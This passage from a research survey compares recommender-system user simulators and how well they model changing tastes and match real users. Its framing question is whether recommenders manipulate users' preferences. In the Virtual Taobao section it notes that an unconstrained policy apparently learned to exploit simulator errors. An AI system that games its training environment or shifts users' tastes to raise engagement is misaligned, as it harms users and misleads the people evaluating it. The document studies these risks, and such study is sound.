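SUBER's catalogue stays the same while the record grows. *Beyond Static Testbeds* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RecInter, in which the items change too. When a simulated user likes, reviews or buys an item, the platform immediately updates the item's attributes. Simulated merchants can reply to users and, according to *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), alter their items in response to feedback. The simulated users run on a language model fine-tuned on interaction data with written reasoning.

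Jin and colleagues report that the platform reproduced brand loyalty and the Matthew effect, in which popular items become more popular. Both can occur even if users' tastes don't change. A customer may keep buying one brand of noodles because they have grown fond of it, or because every purchase adds a good review and the merchant has fixed what customers complained about. Some of what persists is therefore outside the user, in the reviews and the product. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by showing the returning customer the original product descriptions.

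### RecoWorld's instructions and mindsets

*RecoWorld* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, mostly at Meta) proposes a simulator in which users can tell the recommender what is wrong. The simulated user goes through a list of items one at a time. For each item, the language model writes down its reasoning, chooses an action and updates the user's "mindset". The actions include clicking, liking, watching for a given number of seconds, skipping and leaving. A user who is about to leave reflects on why and may give an instruction, such as a request for something more interesting. The recommender then makes a new list, and the session continues until the user leaves without giving an instruction.

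The language model's output determines when the simulated user leaves, whereas in KuaiSim a patience variable triggers the exit. The recommender's reward is retention, defined as long sessions and short gaps between them.

RecoWorld's design explicitly allows tastes to change. It represents them as a latent state $z_t$ that moves with each mindset update:

$$z_t=z_{t-1}+\Delta m_t,\qquad \Delta m_t=f(M_t,\,C_t,\,r_t,\,\Delta_t)$$

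Here, $M_t$ is the user's memory, $C_t$ is the context, such as the time of day, and $r_t$ is the model's written reasoning. The term $\Delta_t$ is any correction the system makes to the user's preference state. The form of $f$ is unspecified. Memory consists of individual interactions, filtered by a learned importance score, and summaries of whole sessions, so a change in mindset can carry over to another day.

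Their demonstration uses GPT-4.1 to play a 30-year-old man who is interested in deep-sea fishing and has liked videos of UFC, a martial arts competition:

| Video | Response | Mindset afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lobster fishing | Watches for 20 seconds | Open to more fishing |
| UFC fight | Watches for 30 seconds and likes it | UFC is a top interest; expects more of it |
| Hairstyling | Skips | Not interested |
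| UFC fight | Watches for 15 seconds, then skips | Choosier about UFC; wants variety |
| Hairstyling | Skips | Not interested; expects less of it |

The mindset column mixes several parts of the user state. Being open to more fishing may be a slightly stronger taste, wanting variety sounds like boredom, and expecting fewer hairstyling videos is a belief about the recommender. A simulator with separate variables for these could let the boredom fade without changing the taste. When the state is written as text, whether that happens depends on how the model interprets yesterday's note the next time it appears in a prompt.

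Users' instructions could provide a way to evaluate a recommender other than by engagement, since it may keep a user's attention even when it fails to follow a request for less political content. Instructions would be less useful for judging changes in preferences, because a user whose tastes had changed would ask for what they now like.

Liu and colleagues call RecoWorld a blueprint and present no experimental results, so nobody yet knows whether a recommender trained on this retention reward would learn to change users' mindsets.

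### PsyBer-Agent's equations for fatigue

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, turn part of the state back into numbers. Each user has a cognitive reserve $C$, an emotional satisfaction $E$ and a self-congruence $S$, all between 0 and 1. After each item, the reserve changes by

$$C\leftarrow C+0.35\left(\frac{\nu+n}{2}-\frac{c+\sigma}{2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the item's novelty, $n$ its mismatch with the user's tastes, $c$ the effort it takes to absorb, and $\sigma$ its similarity to recent items. The program keeps the result between 0 and 1.

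For example, a cooking fan with a reserve of 0.5 watches a cooking video with a mismatch of 0.2 and an effort of 0.4. If it is the fan's first video, novelty is 1 and similarity is 0, so the reserve rises to 0.64. Near-identical videos after that have a novelty of about 0 and a similarity of about 1. Each one lowers the reserve by 0.21, and the fourth repeat uses up what is left. Mismatch raises the reserve because Zhang and colleagues assume unfamiliar things arouse curiosity.

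Recommendations change how tired or satisfied the simulated user is, but they can't change the user's tastes. Before the simulation starts, the program calculates three "anchors" to represent those tastes, one each from the user's profile, long-term history and latest interactions. It compares every new video with these same anchors.

Zhang and colleagues come close to supplying the missing variable for what users want their tastes to be. They call a user's long-term history the "ideal" self and the latest interactions the "real" self. An item that suits the real self better than the ideal one, as a guilty pleasure might, lowers self-congruence. But both selves come from past behaviour, which, as *Recommended Selves* argues, can't reveal what users want their tastes to be.

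Fatigue doesn't make the simulated user leave either. The user can only click an item or go to the next page, and the prompt forbids going to the next page twice in a row, so even an exhausted user keeps clicking. The prompt also presents the psychological state as a hint that the language model may override.

In the main experiment, 500 people and 500 simulated users each completed ten rounds with the same recommender. The click rate was 30.0 percent for people and 29.6 percent for simulated users. The simulated rate fell to 27.8 percent without the memory, and to 25.0 percent when the profile was also removed. In a separate test on film records, Zhang and colleagues found that the simulated user took the same action as the real one 28.0 percent of the time with the psychological equations and 24.5 percent of the time without them.

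Hiding 10, 20 or 30 percent of a user's clicks and history left every decision unchanged, a result that matters more for the question of influence. Zhang and colleagues count this as robustness, but it may mean that a recommender has little to gain by adding to the history.

### Fitting language-model users to human records

A prompt alone gives a user who behaves as the language model expects people to behave. In *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026), a team at Woven by Toyota trains the model on records of real sessions in two ways:

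1. The model learns to predict which page follows an action, for example that clicking on a product leads to its details.
2. At each recorded step, the program samples three actions that the model considers plausible but the person did not take, and finds out where they lead. The model writes an explanation of why the person's own choice was better and suited their persona better. It then trains on these explanations together with the real choices.

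On recorded shopping sessions, AlignUSER predicted the exact next action 51 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for prompted GPT-4.1. AlignUSER's simulated users visited 5.1 pages per session, and the real shoppers visited 5.3. Agent4Rec's users visited 4.0, partly because they tended to leave too early. AlignUSER learns from recorded sessions when users leave, so it needs no rule for fatigue.

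The "state" that AlignUSER learns to predict is the web page, not the user. Its training does not teach the model how a month of recommendations changes a person, and the persona stays fixed. Sessions last a few dozen steps at most. Bougie and colleagues acknowledge that news reading or social media feeds may require more persistent memory and explicit long-term goals.

*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) describes ContextSim, a simulator from the same team that also trains on explanations of real choices but simulates each user's daily life as well. The program writes a schedule for each user, with activities, places, moods, budgets and reasons for opening the app. One memory stores interactions and another stores feelings such as fatigue and satisfaction. Before each action, the model estimates the user's fatigue, curiosity and boredom. Afterwards, it writes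 a short reflection on the decision and on how the user's tastes are evolving. The user's tastes can therefore change, and how they change depends on these reflections.

The schedule creates a new source of false alarms. A simulated user who has just moved house looks at furniture instead of luggage, even though their taste hasn't changed and the recommender hasn't influenced them. An experimenter comparing two recommenders therefore has to give the user the same schedule under both.

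The realism tests for these simulators also favour fixed tastes, because GPT-4o judges whether a user's behaviour fits the persona. ContextSim's users were consistent in 84 percent of steps and contradictory in 5 percent, while Agent4Rec's were consistent in 22 percent and contradictory in 35 percent. This test is sensible for a short shopping session, but over a year, a user whose tastes had really changed would look increasingly inconsistent with the original persona. Developers who optimise for this score would therefore train simulated users not to change in this way.

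### The five conditions applied

| Condition | SUBER | RecoWorld, as designed | PsyBer-Agent | ContextSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences can change | Not in the profile, but remembered ratings can shift later ones | Yes, through mindset updates | No | Yes, through written reflections |
| What the recommender shows affects how they change | Yes, through the record | Yes | No | Yes, through the record |
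| Some preferences yield more reward | Probably, since some films get higher ratings | Depends on the language model | Yes, but no user moves from one to another | Depends on the language model |
| The reward covers the time after a change | Only if training credits a recommendation with the same user's later ratings | Yes, through retention | There is no change to cover | Only if the experimenter trains a planner |
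| A yardstick other than engagement | The genres in the profile | The user's instructions | Satisfaction and self-congruence | Satisfaction |

None of the experiments described in this section measured how much a recommender changed its users' tastes. *Multi-Agent Video Recommenders* reports that Agent4Rec has reproduced filter bubbles, but these can form even when tastes are fixed, as in the T-RECS experiments.

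### Can an experimenter read a taste as a number?

A simulated user whose state is text has no variable that stores its tastes, but an experimenter can measure them by asking questions. One could save a copy of the user before a month of recommendations and another after it, have both rate the same fifty films, and compare the ratings. Leaving the answers out of the user's record keeps the test from changing the user, which no survey of real people can guarantee. The earlier copy could also rate everything the later one chose, which would show how good those choices are by the user's initial tastes, the standard Carroll and colleagues use to judge a change. Asking again in a prompt set several weeks later might distinguish boredom from a change of taste, if the model simulates boredom as wearing off.

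A simulated user's answers depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the user. SUBER's film environment scored 0.81 on its tests of realism when ratings ran from 0 to 9, but 0.50 when they ran from 1 to 10 and the prompt was otherwise the same, because the model can produce the number 10 in two different ways. So a before-and-after comparison has to keep the wording of the prompt identical.

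What simulated users write can also differ from what they do. Zhang and colleagues showed positive or negative comments to the simulated users in PsyBer-Agent. In seven of eight settings, the users' own comments matched that tone at least 99 percent of the time, yet seeing positive comments never raised the chance of a click or similar interaction by more than 1.6 percentage points. An experiment that measured only what users wrote would have greatly overestimated the effect on clicks. Having simulated users choose between items as well as rate them is a safer test of their tastes.

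### Rerunning users and paying for long training

In principle, an experimenter can easily run the same user under another policy by restoring the saved profile and record and connecting a different recommender. For Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, the frozen version would keep new entries out of the user's prompt, much as with KuaiSim's histories. In RecInter, the items would have to keep changing in both versions so that only the user's memory differed. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a fair comparison needs many copies of each user. It also needs the same model throughout. SUBER can run on downloadable models that fit on a single graphics card, but PsyBer-Agent mostly calls a vendor's service, and an update to that service could change every user between two runs.

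Simulating users with language models is no longer too expensive for training recommenders. Zhang and colleagues' simulator cost about $4.45 per thousand runs and completed around four runs per second. If each run has ten decisions, as in the comparison with people, the 1.6 million steps that SUBER used for each algorithm would cost about $700 and take eleven hours.

Slow changes in taste cost more to study because they may take the 10,000 to 100,000 steps that Mladenov and colleagues reported for real users. At the same rates, following a thousand users for 10,000 steps each would cost about $4,450 and take nearly three days. Following them for 100,000 steps would cost $44,500 and take four weeks. The frozen version would double both figures, and a learner might need many such rounds.

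It is also unclear whether the simulated users would keep performing well for that long. PsyBer-Agent's performance on Zhang and colleagues' main measure was 19 percent lower in runs of 50 steps than in short runs, and 55 percent lower at 100 steps. Another measure, which compares the items that simulated and real users saw, improved in the longer runs, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Even the longest of these runs covers only a hundredth of the shortest period that Mladenov and colleagues had in mind.

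## Have these simulators been checked against real users?

Researchers have checked several of these simulators against real users, but only for short-term behaviour such as clicks, purchases and the length of a visit. Some did well. A search policy trained in Virtual Taobao led to more sales in the real shop, and simulated users of YouTube Music predicted well how real users would respond to a new policy. None of these checks measured whether users' tastes changed, yet any finding about manipulation depends on how the simulator models that change.

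### Predicting recorded clicks

The simplest check is whether a simulator can predict the clicks in a log. Zhao and colleagues compared KuaiSim with four other simulators on AUC. This is the probability that a simulator scores a randomly chosen clicked recommendation higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. They also trained a recommender with each simulator and reported the recommender's total reward per session.

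| Simulator | AUC for clicks | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| KuaiSim | 0.7234 | 10.08 |
| RL4RS | 0.6929 | 9.24 |
| Virtual Taobao | 0.6866 | 9.57 |
| RecSim | 0.6842 | 9.35 |
| RecoGym | 0.6729 | 7.19 |

KuaiSim thus ranks such a pair correctly 72 percent of the time and RecoGym 67 percent. But KuaiSim's developers rebuilt the other four simulators to run on the KuaiRand data. RecSim and RecoGym normally have hand-written users, so their scores apply to these adaptations, not the released programs.

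A simulator can also reach an AUC of 0.72 without capturing anyone's individual tastes. Suppose half of the videos get clicks from 70 percent of viewers and the other half from 25 percent, regardless of who is watching. A model that knows only which half a video belongs to would have an AUC of 0.73. This matters for KuaiSim because Si and Wei found that its click responses vary little across users. AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a simulator that halved every click probability would have the same AUC.

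Zhao and colleagues are wrong to treat the higher reward as further evidence of accuracy. If they scored each recommender in the simulator it was trained in, the reward partly reflects how readily that simulator's users click, and a simulator whose users clicked on everything would score highest. If they scored all five recommenders in KuaiSim, the one trained there had an advantage.

Results also depend on the simulator when a language model plays the user. *SimRec* (2026) changed only the model that played the user. Compared with Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-5.1 improved all three measures of recommendation accuracy, while Kimi-K2.6 improved one and worsened two. The paper notes that this doesn't show which model gives more faithful feedback. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) says that even if several simulators agree, researchers still need to check results with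 people before making claims about real users.

### Virtual Taobao's live trial

Shi and colleagues first compared their artificial customers with real ones offline. They generated a million customers and found that the mix of search categories and purchasing power was close to that on Taobao. The purchase rate within each group was also close.

They also tested how quickly the simulator went out of date by training a policy in a simulator built from one day's records, then running it in others built from records a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over a random policy shrank more slowly than that of a policy trained on simulated customers that copied recorded responses, which did worse than random after a month. These later tests also took place in simulators, so errors common to all the simulators would not have shown up.

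In the live trial, Shi and colleagues compared the simulator-trained policy, one at a time, with two policies fitted directly to the same records to imitate rankings that had led to purchases. Customers bought something on 10.1 percent of the pages the simulator-trained policy ranked, compared with 9.6 and 9.8 percent for the others, and it raised revenue by more than 2 percent. In a separate live comparison, the policy trained with the Action Norm Constraint always produced more sales than one trained without it, which suggests that the unconstrained policy had learned to exploit errors in the simulator.

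The simulator was therefore accurate enough to produce a better policy than two reasonable alternatives, but its predicted purchase rates could still have been wrong, as long as it favoured the right rankings. The trial also measured sales rather than the search engine's effect on customers. RecoMind's live success at Pinterest is the same kind of evidence.

### Google's forecasts for YouTube Music

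Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, compared forecasts with results more directly. New users of YouTube Music scroll through a list of artists and pick the ones they like, while a policy decides which artists to show next. The researchers used RecSim NG to train simulated users on records from an earlier policy and connected them to the production system. They then tested a new policy on these simulated users, one that favoured the artists each user seemed most likely to pick.

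| | Users | Change in artists picked | Change in artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. On both measures the simulation came closer to the launch result than the live experiment did, but the live experiment's intervals are so wide that this may be luck. The simulation's intervals are narrower, but they can understate its error, because adding simulated users reduces random noise but doesn't correct mistakes in the user model.

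A second test compared three versions of a policy that balanced likely picks against musical variety. The simulator correctly predicted their order by number of artists picked. When Hsu and colleagues split the launch data into three smaller experiments, only one gave the right order. However, a random guess would get the order right one time in six, and the differences between the versions were small compared with the uncertainty. For the best version, the simulator predicted a gain of 2.35 percent, but the actual gain at launch was 0.79 percent. The simulator did worse on the number of artists shown, predicting small increases for all three versions when two of them had small decreases.

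Hsu and colleagues attribute the good forecasts partly to the new policy not being "radically different" from earlier ones. Their simulated users also have fixed musical tastes and take part in a single session. The researchers inferred these tastes from what real users played in the weeks after signing up, when YouTube Music was already making recommendations. They acknowledge that the recommendations influenced what people played, but expect this influence to shrink over a longer period, as people search for music themselves and the recommender experiments with what it shows them. The influence may hardly matter for forecasting which artists people pick, but it would be a serious flaw in a study of manipulation, because the model would count tastes the recommender had created as ones the user had from the start.

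The newer benchmark *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lets other researchers make this kind of comparison. It provides 64,729 recorded shopping sessions and the results of a live A/B test of two recommendation policies, which researchers can also run on simulated shoppers. Of the simulators Zhao, Tang and colleagues tested, their own came closest to the real difference between the policies. The benchmark also links the sessions of 5,768 users across about ten visits each. These records could help show how tastes change, but the benchmark uses them to test whether simulated users keep their tendencies from visit to visit. Like the persona tests for language-model users, this test could penalise a simulator for a realistic change of taste.

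### Reactions to an unfamiliar recommender

A claim about manipulation usually concerns a policy unlike those in the logs, such as one that shows someone almost nothing but chess for a month. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing check of how simulators handle unfamiliar policies in *ConvApparel*. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes with a chatbot that was sometimes competent and sometimes deliberately confusing, misreading requests and dwelling on trivia. People reported more than twice as much frustration with the bad assistant. A realistic simulator should predict this reaction even if it has learned only from conversations with the good one.

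All three simulators in the study differed noticeably from real people. The two that used recorded conversations adapted to an unfamiliar assistant more realistically than the one that relied on a prompt alone. This is the right kind of test for a claim about manipulation, but it covers frustration within a single conversation, not changes in what people like to wear.

A short test can also miss an error that matters over a longer period. *Autonomous Information Seeking* warns that small errors in simulated responses can compound into a misleading picture of long-term welfare. Suppose each chess video moves a real person's tastes 0.1 percent of the remaining distance towards chess, while a simulator assumes 0.2 percent. After ten videos, the real and simulated shifts are 1 and 2 percent, a difference few experiments could detect. After a thousand videos, they are 63 and 86 percent.

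### Field experiments on slow change

Platforms have measured slow changes in their users, mostly in how they respond to advertising. An ordinary A/B test that shows one group more ads can't isolate such a change, because the group's clicks depend both on the extra ads and on any change in its willingness to click. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the two effects by showing both groups the same ads again after a treatment of about three months. Any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had experienced before.

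To track the change as it happened, they also showed the extra ads to a different group of people each day, drawn from users who normally saw the usual number. On any given day, this group and the long-term group saw the same ads and differed only in how many ads they had seen on earlier days.

Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. The curves were roughly exponential:

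$$\text{change after } t \text{ days}=L\,(1-2^{-t/h})$$

where $L$ is the eventual change and $h$ is the time it takes to get halfway. If $h$ were 30 days, a two-week experiment would capture 28 percent of the change and a three-month one 88 percent. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, partly because of these studies.

Recommendations can have lasting effects too. *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm et al., 2018) reports that more varied recommendations increased engagement in both the short and the long term. Engagement figures can't show whether viewers developed new interests, became more satisfied or formed a habit.

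Later field studies have also followed users over long periods. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments designed to measure how members' behaviour changes over time when they see more or fewer ads. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) uses a nine-year Facebook experiment in which one group of users saw no ads, and explains that people can take a while to adjust. A similar group without personalised recommendations would be valuable for studying tastes.

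An experiment at Spotify came closer to testing for a lasting change in what people choose. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, covers 852,937 users who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, some saw podcasts chosen to match their music listening, and the rest saw podcasts popular with people of the same age, sex and country. Personalised recommendations increased the number of podcasts streamed per user by 29 percent and narrowed the range of categories each person listened to. Both effects faded quickly after the experiment ended.

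This is some evidence against the fastest rules for taste change, such as RECGym's default, under which three or four recommendations can transform a user's tastes. The evidence isn't strong, because users had little exposure to the recommendations. The row of recommendations disappeared as soon as a user streamed or followed any podcast, and its contents never changed during the two weeks. The average could also hide lasting changes in a minority of users.

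### A test for changes in taste

These field methods suggest how researchers could check a simulator's rule for taste change:

1. Randomly assign real users to recommenders that show different amounts of a harmless subject, such as gardening, for several months.
2. Fit the simulator to the results from some of these recommenders, and have it forecast the tastes of users who had one of the others.
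3. Show all the real users the same randomly chosen items, and compare their choices with the forecast.
4. Repeat the comparison a few weeks later, when any boredom should have worn off.

Google could return both groups to its ordinary ads, but the same step would not work with an ordinary personalised recommender. The recommender would still have a different history for each group and would show them different items, so their choices could differ even if their tastes were the same.

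A simulator that passed would have a tested rule for how a harmless interest grows, but the test would not show how people respond to extremist or addictive material. A company could hardly justify exposing people to months of such material to find out.

### What stylised users are good for

Ie and colleagues designed RecSim to simulate stylised users that isolate one aspect of behaviour at a time. They weren't trying to build a "perfect" simulator and never meant its simulated users to pass a test against real users. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) defends simplified simulations on similar grounds. An experimenter can switch changes in the user on and off while keeping everything else fixed, which is impossible with real people.

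This justifies using RecSim to compare learning algorithms, for instance to see which ones can plan when satisfaction is hidden. It also justifies planting a known incentive in a simulator to see whether a proposed test detects it. But it doesn't justify estimating how much a real platform changes its users, or approving a policy because it didn't change simulated users' tastes.

Even where Ie and colleagues consider simulation justified, they want the simulated aspect to resemble something found in real systems. The chocolate and kale environment has some support for this. If its recommender keeps showing the same kind of item, the score that determines the user's satisfaction approaches a new level exponentially, much as willingness to click did in Google's ad experiments. No comparable field measurements support the rules for taste change in SlateQ, SARDINE and RECGym.
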